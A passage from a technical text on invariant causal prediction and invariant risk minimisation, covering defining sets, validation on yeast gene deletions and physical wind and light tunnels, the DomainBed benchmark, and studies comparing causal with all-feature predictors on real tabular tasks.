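Variable names are less helpful when several variables can replace one another. In the example where cloud cover W affects the river only through rainfall X1, ICP returns no variables. But every accepted set contains W or X1, so {W, X1} is what Heinze-Deml and colleagues call a defining set. With probability at least 1 − α, at least one of the two is a parent, although the data don't show which.

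In the fertility data, the pair of child mortality rates was the smallest of seven defining sets. Each of the other six contains under-five mortality and two more variables, such as GDP per capita and urban population. The 90% guarantee covers all seven sets at once. The larger sets are harder to use because knowing that at least one of three variables is a cause gives little guidance on what to change.

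Defining sets also help predict the effect of a policy. Each accepted set has a fitted model, and Heinze-Deml and colleagues compared these models' predictions for Nigeria, starting from its 1993 values. When they changed either infant mortality or under-five mortality alone, the accepted models gave no consistent effect, because some of them leave out the changed variable. When they changed both together, every accepted model predicted that fertility rises with child mortality.

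They then lowered both rates to the European average for each African country in 2013. The models predicted lower fertility in most countries, and the exceptions typically had rates close to European levels already. A random forest that treats all nine variables as direct causes gave much narrower intervals, which understate the uncertainty about the causes. ICP's intervals are guaranteed only 80% coverage here, because α is 10%.

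*Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the observation that, when features are correlated, several different sets can be about equally stable and predictive. Its method samples many sets, favouring those whose loss is low on average and varies little between environments, and uses ICP to score how stable each feature seems. The result is again a list of named features, but the paper describes invariance as a soft preference, not as causal discovery. The list has no error rate and shouldn't be read as a list of causes.

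Godon and colleagues combine readable rules with tests of invariance in a method for large numbers of variables. The method builds a rule such as "A and B and C" one condition at a time. It adds a condition only if the frequency of the target doesn't detectably differ between environments among the cases that pass the earlier conditions but fail the new one. It stops when the cases that pass every condition show no detectable difference either. In the simulation described above, it found the right causes in 86% to 99% of runs, even with up to 200 irrelevant variables.

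They also tried it on six real datasets, for which other researchers had listed the likely causes. In four of the six, the rules with ten conditions contained more of the listed causes than rules built without the invariance tests. The rules built with the tests were often less accurate. Their error rose from 27% to 32% for predicting income and from 38% to 46% for predicting whether a patient returns to hospital. The method assumes that the target follows a rule of this form. Its proof also assumes that every test gives the right answer, so the method has no overall error rate like ICP's.

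### Readable coefficients from IRM

When IRM fits a linear predictor to named columns, its weights are as easy to read as any regression's and can be more informative than ICP's output. With environments A and C, or A and D, IRM's weights correctly show rainfall as the only cause, while ICP returns nothing.

It is hard to know when to believe IRM's weights. Given A and B, IRM gives the gauge as much weight as rainfall, and nothing in the output suggests that the gauge is less reliable. Small weights are also hard to interpret, because they depend on λ and IRM has no rule for when a weight counts as zero.

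### Inspecting an IRM network

With a neural network there are no such weights to read, but several tools can show how the network behaves.

One way to check an IRM model is to plot the average target against the model's output in each environment. If the model satisfies IRM's constraint, the curves coincide wherever the environments' outputs overlap. These plots can reveal failures that the IRMv1 penalty misses. In the two-bit example from the previous section, IRMv1's predictor has zero penalty, but when its output is 0.29, the average target is 0.38 in one environment and 0.50 in the other.

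Matching curves don't prove that the model uses causes. The predictor (X1 + X2)/2 passes this check in A and B, where the average river level equals the prediction. The problem shows up only in a new environment, C, where the average river level rises by only 2/3 of a unit for each unit of the prediction. The curves can even match for a predictor that uses only spurious features, such as the sum of greenness and brightness in the previous section.

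Attribution maps show which parts of an input most affect the output. Two common tools are LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs around one input, and SHAP, which divides the prediction among the inputs. A map that highlights the grass around a cow is evidence that the network relies on the background. A map that highlights the cow is less conclusive, because it doesn't show whether the network uses the animal's shape or the colour of its coat. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs points out that LIME and SHAP explain how the model works rather than how the world works. If the model relies on a spurious correlation, the attributions will reflect it.

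A probe is a small classifier that predicts a named property, such as colour, from a network's internal values. Probes can find a feature that the network doesn't use. For example, a network on Colored MNIST might ignore colour and output only whether the digit is above 4. Because the digit and the colour both match the label more often than not in training, a probe could still guess the colour from the network's output with 65% accuracy in one training environment and 70% in the other. Pictures with randomly assigned colours make a fairer test, because the probe's accuracy would fall to 50%. Even then, a successful probe on a hidden layer shows only that the layer contains the information, and later layers may ignore it.

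Better tools of this kind couldn't prove that a feature is a cause either. In both A and B, the running example has the same distribution as the alternative model in which the gauge moves the river. IRM would learn the same predictor from both models, so every plot, map and probe would give the same result, although the gauge is a cause in only one model. ICP can't tell the two models apart either, but it leaves the gauge out instead of giving it a weight.

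### Learning concepts first, then testing them

ICP could be useful for images if the columns were concepts like "horns" or "grass" instead of pixels. People can tag each picture with such concepts by hand, or an algorithm can learn a small number of latent variables, meaning hidden quantities that summarise the picture. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a method called iCaRL that takes the second route:

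1. Train an encoder that converts each input, together with its environment label, into latent variables.
2. Find the target's parents among these variables with the PC algorithm, which uses tests of conditional independence to work out the possible causal graphs.
3. Train a classifier on the parents.

This makes the search manageable, because a dozen latent variables have only 4,096 subsets. It improves interpretability less. Step 2 is not ICP and doesn't limit false causes as ICP does. The latent variables also have no names, so someone has to vary each one, see how the picture changes and decide what to call it. In a related project described in the survey, Mao and colleagues did this with an image generator and identified factors that control the background and the angle of view. Two other methods in the survey, LaCIM and CSG, separate the latent variables only into content, which affects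 the label, and style, which doesn't.

Small errors in the first stage can also produce false causes in the second. Suppose an algorithm learns the gauge reading X2 perfectly, but its "rainfall" variable is really U = X1 + 0.1·X2. When U is the only predictor, its coefficient changes from 0.98 in A to 0.93 in B. With enough data, ICP rejects the empty set, {U} and {X2}, but accepts {U, X2}, because U and X2 together contain the same information as X1 and X2. ICP therefore returns the gauge as a cause, which it wouldn't have done with an exact measurement of rainfall. More data makes this mistake more likely, and the error rate α doesn't limit its probability, because the true parent isn't among the variables ICP receives.

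Hand-made tags can have the same problem if, for example, annotators are quicker to tick "cow-shaped" when they see grass. But annotators can tag pictures with the background removed, and the tags have names from the start. Hand-made tags seem the better choice for someone who wants an interpretable result and has few enough concepts to tag.

Even accurate, well-named concepts may not be causes of the target. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs explain that if people label pictures by looking at them, the picture causes the label. If the label instead records a disease, confirmed by following the patient over time, the disease causes what appears on the scan. *Causal Machine Learning* notes that the target may then have no causes among the inputs, which leaves a predictor based only on causes with nothing to use. IRM has trouble too. According to *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised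 Representation Learning* (2022), there is usually no invariant predictor in this case, because the frequency of each label can change between environments. One therefore needs to know where the labels came from before interpreting any concept as a cause.

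## Checking the features against interventions and new environments

Checking whether a recovered feature causes the target requires an intervention on that feature, while checking whether a predictor works in new environments requires labelled data from an environment not used to build it. Passing one check is weak evidence of passing the other. For example, moving the gauge by hand doesn't change the river, so the gauge is not a cause. But in a new country with an equally accurate gauge, the average of rainfall and the gauge reading, (X1 + X2)/2, has half the risk of rainfall alone.

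### Testing for causes with held-out interventions

The simplest test is to change the suspected cause and see whether the target responds. This detects indirect causes as well as direct ones. Thicker cloud cover raises the river by bringing rain, so cloud cover would pass the test even if it had no direct effect. Testing for a direct effect would require holding rainfall fixed while changing the cloud cover, and few datasets contain experiments like that.

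Peters and colleagues tested ICP in this way on the yeast data mentioned earlier, which give the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of normal (wild-type) yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lack one gene. They took each gene in turn as the target and looked for other genes that affect it:

1. Split the 1,479 deleted genes into three groups.
2. To find effects of the genes in one group, use the normal samples as one environment and the strains from the other two groups as the second.
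3. Leave out any strain that lacks the target gene itself, because that deletion is an intervention on Y.
4. Shortlist ten candidate causes, then run ICP on sets of up to three. The significance level is 0.01 divided by 1,479, to allow for the number of possible causes.
5. Check each predicted effect in the strain that lacks the predicted cause.

Step 2 keeps the test data out of the training data. For example, if ICP predicts that gene 5954 affects gene 4710, the strain without gene 5954 is used to test that prediction, so ICP must not have trained on it. Leaving out one strain at a time would keep more data for training, but it would take about nine million runs of ICP instead of 18,510.

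A prediction counted as correct if the target's activity in the test strain fell in the lowest or highest 1% of its normal range. The deleted gene's own activity also had to be that extreme, which ruled out 38 of the 1,479 deletions. Random guessing is right about 9.2% of the time, because that share of all pairs meets this standard.

ICP made eight predictions that the data could test, and six were correct. The rival methods don't provide significance levels, so Peters and colleagues took the eight strongest effects from each.

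| Method | Correct out of 8 |
|---|---|
| ICP, Method II | 6 |
| ICP, Method I | 6 |
| IDA with GIES (a graph search on all the data) | 2 |
| IDA with the PC algorithm (normal samples only) | 2 |
| Correlation in all the data | 2 |
| Correlation in the normal samples | 1 |
| Random guessing, on average | 0.7 |

IDA estimates the size of causal effects from a fitted graph. If the guesses were independent, the chance of getting at least six right at random would be about 1 in 70,000, so luck is an implausible explanation.

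The result is more sensitive to the cut-off for fit. Loosening the cut-off for the best set's p-value from 0.1 to 0.01 gave nine correct predictions out of 21, so only three of the 13 extra predictions were right. When the lasso was used for the shortlist, five of eight predictions were correct at the stricter cut-off and eight of 17 at the looser one. All of these rates are well above chance.

ICP also found very few effects. By the same standard, the nine million pairs include more than 800,000 effects. Many of these are indirect or due to noise (the target would fall in one of the extremes about 2% of the time even if the deletion had no effect), but six is still a tiny number. The yeast study supports trusting the causes that ICP does identify.

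*Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation* (Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues, 2016) repeated the test on the same data with a stricter standard, which required the deletion to push the activity of both genes outside the range of all the other samples. At most two strains can do this for any target gene, those with its highest and lowest activity, and only about 0.1% of pairs qualify. Meinshausen and colleagues used five groups instead of three and ranked the pairs by how often ICP selected them on random subsamples.

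Seven of ICP's top 20 pairs met this standard, including all of the top four. Of 25 pairs picked at random, 0.03 would meet it on average. The earlier success therefore probably didn't depend on a lenient definition, but this isn't an independent replication, because the data and several of the authors are the same.

Neither analysis shows that the effects are direct. Meinshausen and colleagues looked for evidence of direct effects in a database of published gene interactions, which listed four of the top 20 pairs. Only one of those four also met the strict standard. The database is a weak check because an interaction between two genes need not be causal, and its recorded direction may not be the direction of the effect.

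Anyone copying this design should define a correct prediction in advance. Meinshausen and colleagues note that the result of an earlier validation on yeast depended heavily on the definition used. They also need to report how often random guesses succeed, since six correct predictions out of eight would mean little if most pairs met the definition.

### Physical systems with known causes

In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) offer a cleaner setting than yeast. They built a wind tunnel and a light tunnel in which a computer sets many of the variables and measures the rest. Physics and controlled experiments establish most of the causal graph, so researchers can compare a method's output with the known parents.

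In one experiment, Gamella and colleagues predicted a light sensor's reading with linear regressions on different sets of variables. The reading's parents in the causal graph are the red, green and blue settings of the lamp. They created the environments by changing the lamp, the sensor settings or the angle of a polarising filter.

The regression on the three parents had the most stable error across environments. Regressions with extra variables had lower error on the training distribution but higher error in environments where an intervention affected those variables directly or indirectly.

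This confirms in a real system that the parents give stable predictions. It doesn't test ICP or IRM, because Gamella and colleagues took the parents from the known graph, and their tests of causal discovery used other algorithms. One of these, PCMCI+, did about as well as random guessing on wind tunnel data, even though the data matched the setting it was designed for. Methods that work in simulations can evidently fail on simple physical systems, so it would be worth running ICP on the chambers.

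### Choosing λ for an unseen environment

Researchers can check prediction by setting aside a whole environment and scoring the finished model on it once. The easiest way to break this rule is to use that environment when choosing IRM's penalty weight λ. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares three ways of choosing such settings, each with its own assumption.

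| Choose the setting that does best on | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Held-back data from all the training environments | The new environment resembles the training ones |
| Each training environment in turn, after training on the others | Old and new environments come from the same distribution of environments |
| Data from the test environment (the "oracle") | Labelled data from the new environment is available |

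Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider the oracle a valid way to run a benchmark. They report it separately, and limit it to 20 settings per method with no early stopping. They also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

In the running example, as on Colored MNIST, both valid rules favour predictors that use the spurious feature. If the training environments are A, B and C, the first rule always picks λ = 0 given enough data, because ERM has the lowest pooled risk by definition.

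The second rule leaves out each environment in turn. The average risk in the left-out environment is 0.81 for ERM and 0.99 for IRM with a very large λ, so this rule also selects ERM. The two methods tie on the worst left-out environment, C, because nothing in the data from the other two leads IRM to drop the gauge. Yet IRM trained on all three environments does far better than ERM when the gauge's noise variance reaches 100.

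Cross-validation can reveal the need for IRM only if the held-out environment changes the spurious relation enough. This is why an earlier section recommended choosing λ on an environment where that relation is much weaker or reversed. The full procedure needs at least four environments:

1. Set one aside as the final test.
2. Set aside another for choosing λ. It should differ from the training data in the way one expects future conditions to differ.
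3. Train ERM and IRM on the remaining two or more. Give both methods the same number of settings to try, and use several random seeds.
4. Pick the best setting of each method on the environment from step 2.
5. Score both once on the test environment, and report the spread over seeds.

Information can also leak through the examples. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used rotated handwritten digits as environments, they put different images in each one, so that no image appeared in both training and test. They also avoided adding rotated images to the training data, since that would build invariance to rotation into the method. With hospital data, each patient should likewise appear in only one environment. Any screening of variables should use only the training environments.

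### DomainBed: IRM against well-tuned ERM

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test bed called DomainBed to compare ERM, IRM and seven other methods under equal conditions. It has seven image datasets, including Colored MNIST and the wildlife photographs from Beery and colleagues. They used each environment in turn as the test. They tried 20 random settings for every method and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

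The following table gives the average test accuracy in per cent.

| How they chose the settings | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back training data | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leaving out one environment | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. IRM's small lead under the oracle comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM averages about 69%, compared with 71% for ERM.

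With held-back training data, most of IRM's deficit comes from one dataset, DomainNet, where IRM scored 35.7% and ERM 41.2%. On the other six, the two methods differ by 0.2 points on average. On the wildlife photographs, IRM scored 47.9% and ERM 47.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

(ERM's 52% on Colored MNIST looks much better than the 17% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported because it averages over three choices of test environment. In two of them, the training environments have opposite colour rules that roughly cancel out, so ERM learns the digit.)

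These results are strong evidence that IRM is unlikely to help on a typical image benchmark, but weaker evidence against the idea of invariance, because the benchmarks may contain few spurious correlations for IRM to remove. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, outside Colored MNIST, the environment changes the pictures but probably not the relation between picture and label. In several of the datasets it changes the style, for example from photographs to cartoons, and a network can't learn what cartoons look like from an invariance penalty.

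ERM also beat the best published results on several of the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network (ResNet-50), strong data augmentation and careful tuning explain this. Beating a poorly tuned ERM is therefore very weak evidence for a new method.

Newer software makes such comparisons easier. *DomainLab* (2024) criticises DomainBed for tying each method to a fixed network and loss, and lets users combine these parts freely. Assessments of invariance methods had changed little by June 2026. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) still say these methods often do worse than ERM on realistic benchmarks.

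ResNet-50 is small by current standards, so the DomainBed figures are weak evidence of how IRM performs on today's large pretrained models. Some research on language models uses "causal features" to mean features inside a model that affect the model's own output. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports that, on unfamiliar kinds of input, these features predicted whether the model's answer was correct significantly better than other internal features did. That is useful for monitoring a model, but it doesn't test whether ICP or IRM can find the causes of a target.

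### Causal features on 16 real tasks

DomainBed compares training methods, so a poor result for IRM could mean that IRM failed to find the causal features. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) avoided this problem by choosing the features themselves. They used 16 tasks with named columns, such as predicting income, unemployment, diabetes and death in hospital. Each task has natural environments, such as racial groups in the diabetes task.

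For each task, Nastl and Hardt consulted published research and sorted the features by their relation to the target:

- *Causal*: the feature almost certainly affects the target, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for. For diabetes, these are sex, education, marital status and former smoking.
- *Arguably causal*: all of the causal features, plus any that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may also affect them. Obesity, diet and exercise are examples.
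- *Anti-causal*: the target almost certainly affects the feature, and the reverse is hard to argue for. High blood pressure and heart disease are in this group.

They trained many kinds of model on each set of features, including boosted trees and neural networks. They chose the settings using held-out data from the training environments, then measured accuracy in the new environments.

Models using all the features had the highest accuracy in both old and new environments on all 16 tasks, up to the margin of error. Models using the arguably causal features came next, and those using only the causal features came last. Using only causal features also didn't reduce the drop in accuracy between environments. The drop was significantly larger than with all the features in seven tasks. It was smaller only when predicting death in hospital, where the causal model predicted the more common outcome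 for everyone.

In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them improved accuracy in new environments, although in theory these features pose the greatest risk. For example, high blood pressure apparently remains a useful sign of diabetes in a different group of people.

Nastl and Hardt also ran IRM on the eight tasks with enough training environments. It never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. They tried ICP on six tasks, and it returned variables in only one.

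The study's main weakness is that its causal lists are probably incomplete. The list for death in hospital has only five of the 7,491 features, and an incomplete set of parents may not give stable predictions. The arguably causal list has 1,445 features and is more likely to contain all the parents, but it may also contain effects of the target.

Nastl and Hardt tested how much a mistake in the lists would matter by removing or adding single features and by trying 500 random subsets per task. Only one task, predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly, gave any exceptions. Accuracy on this task rose when they removed the skill that the question tests, although this skill surely affects the answer. Perhaps its effect differs between environments, which would break the assumption of invariance. Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists expect such differences. For example,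 smaller classes seem to have helped pupils much more in Tennessee than in California.

Nastl and Hardt say that their results don't contradict the theory, but argue that supporters of causal methods now need to produce real benchmarks where these methods outperform the alternatives. They mention one promising case, a 2024 study by Salaudeen and Koyejo that includes the wildlife photographs. Kostin and colleagues suggest that the general pattern arises because the training environments usually don't identify the invariant features, and because those features, even when identified, can be weak predictors in the environment of interest.

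### Worst-case and average performance

As explained in the first section, the causal predictor has the lowest worst-case risk if interventions on the features can be arbitrarily large. But a benchmark measures performance in a few environments, where the changes may be mild.

The running example shows how much an environment must change before the causal predictor does better than the pooled one. If only the gauge's noise variance c changes, rainfall alone always has a risk of 1, while the pooled predictor (X1 + X2)/2 has a risk of (1 + c)/4. The causal predictor therefore has lower risk only when c exceeds 3, more than triple its original value. If only rainfall changes, the pooled predictor is always better, so a benchmark made of such environments would favour ERM even over a predictor that uses the true causes.

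The choice also depends on how often severe changes occur. Suppose c is usually 1 but 100 in a few environments. The pooled predictor then has the lower average risk unless the gauge fails in more than about one environment in 50. Someone setting flood alarms might still prefer rainfall alone, because a single large error could be disastrous.

In simulations, Nastl and Hardt found that causal features gave the best accuracy in new environments only after a strong shift. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) describes a simulated study of lung cancer in which a model with all the features did slightly better than the causal model on new observational data. The causal model did better on a simulated randomised trial, where the experimenter's control changes how the features relate to one another.

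Nastl and Hardt suggest another reason using all the features works so well on tabular data. If the environments differ only in how common each combination of features is, the best classifier is the same in all of them. A flexible model with enough data can get close to that classifier, so leaving out features only loses information. Environments A and B are an example, since the best weights on rainfall and the gauge are (1/2, 1/2) in both.

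### Using a few labelled examples

With a small labelled sample from the new environment, one can choose between predictors without guessing how large the change will be. Kostin and colleagues study this for linear regression. One uses the plentiful old data to train a predictor on each of several feature sets that might be invariant, then uses the new sample to choose among the predictors or combine them.

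The sets that ICP accepts are natural candidates, even when their intersection is empty. Kostin and colleagues note that if Y's equation doesn't change, at least one set that is invariant across the old environments is also invariant in the new one.

In environments A and B, ICP accepts {X1} and {X1, X2}, which give the predictors X1 and (X1 + X2)/2. When c is 100 in the new environment, their risks are 1 and 25.25. By a rough calculation, about nine labelled observations are enough for the difference in average squared error to exceed two standard errors. When c is 4, the risks are 1 and 1.25, and the same comparison needs about 260 observations.

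Kostin and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the candidates' risks in the new environment are far enough apart and the old data are plentiful, a small sample is enough to match the best candidate. The required gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n for a sample of size n, provided the feature distributions in the old and new environments aren't too different. With a smaller gap, no method can reliably exploit the candidates. Large changes tend to produce large gaps, so causal knowledge helps most when conditions change a lot.

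Their procedure also protects against bad candidates by first fitting a regression to part of the new sample alone, then discarding any candidate whose predictions are too far from that regression's. If no candidates remain, it returns the regression. This matters in cases like environment D, where the river's own equation has changed and perhaps none of the previously invariant sets is still invariant.

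With only 50 labelled examples, one might use 30 to choose a predictor and the other 20 to test it. Twenty examples are enough to detect a large failure, like that of the silted gauge, but not a difference of a few per cent.
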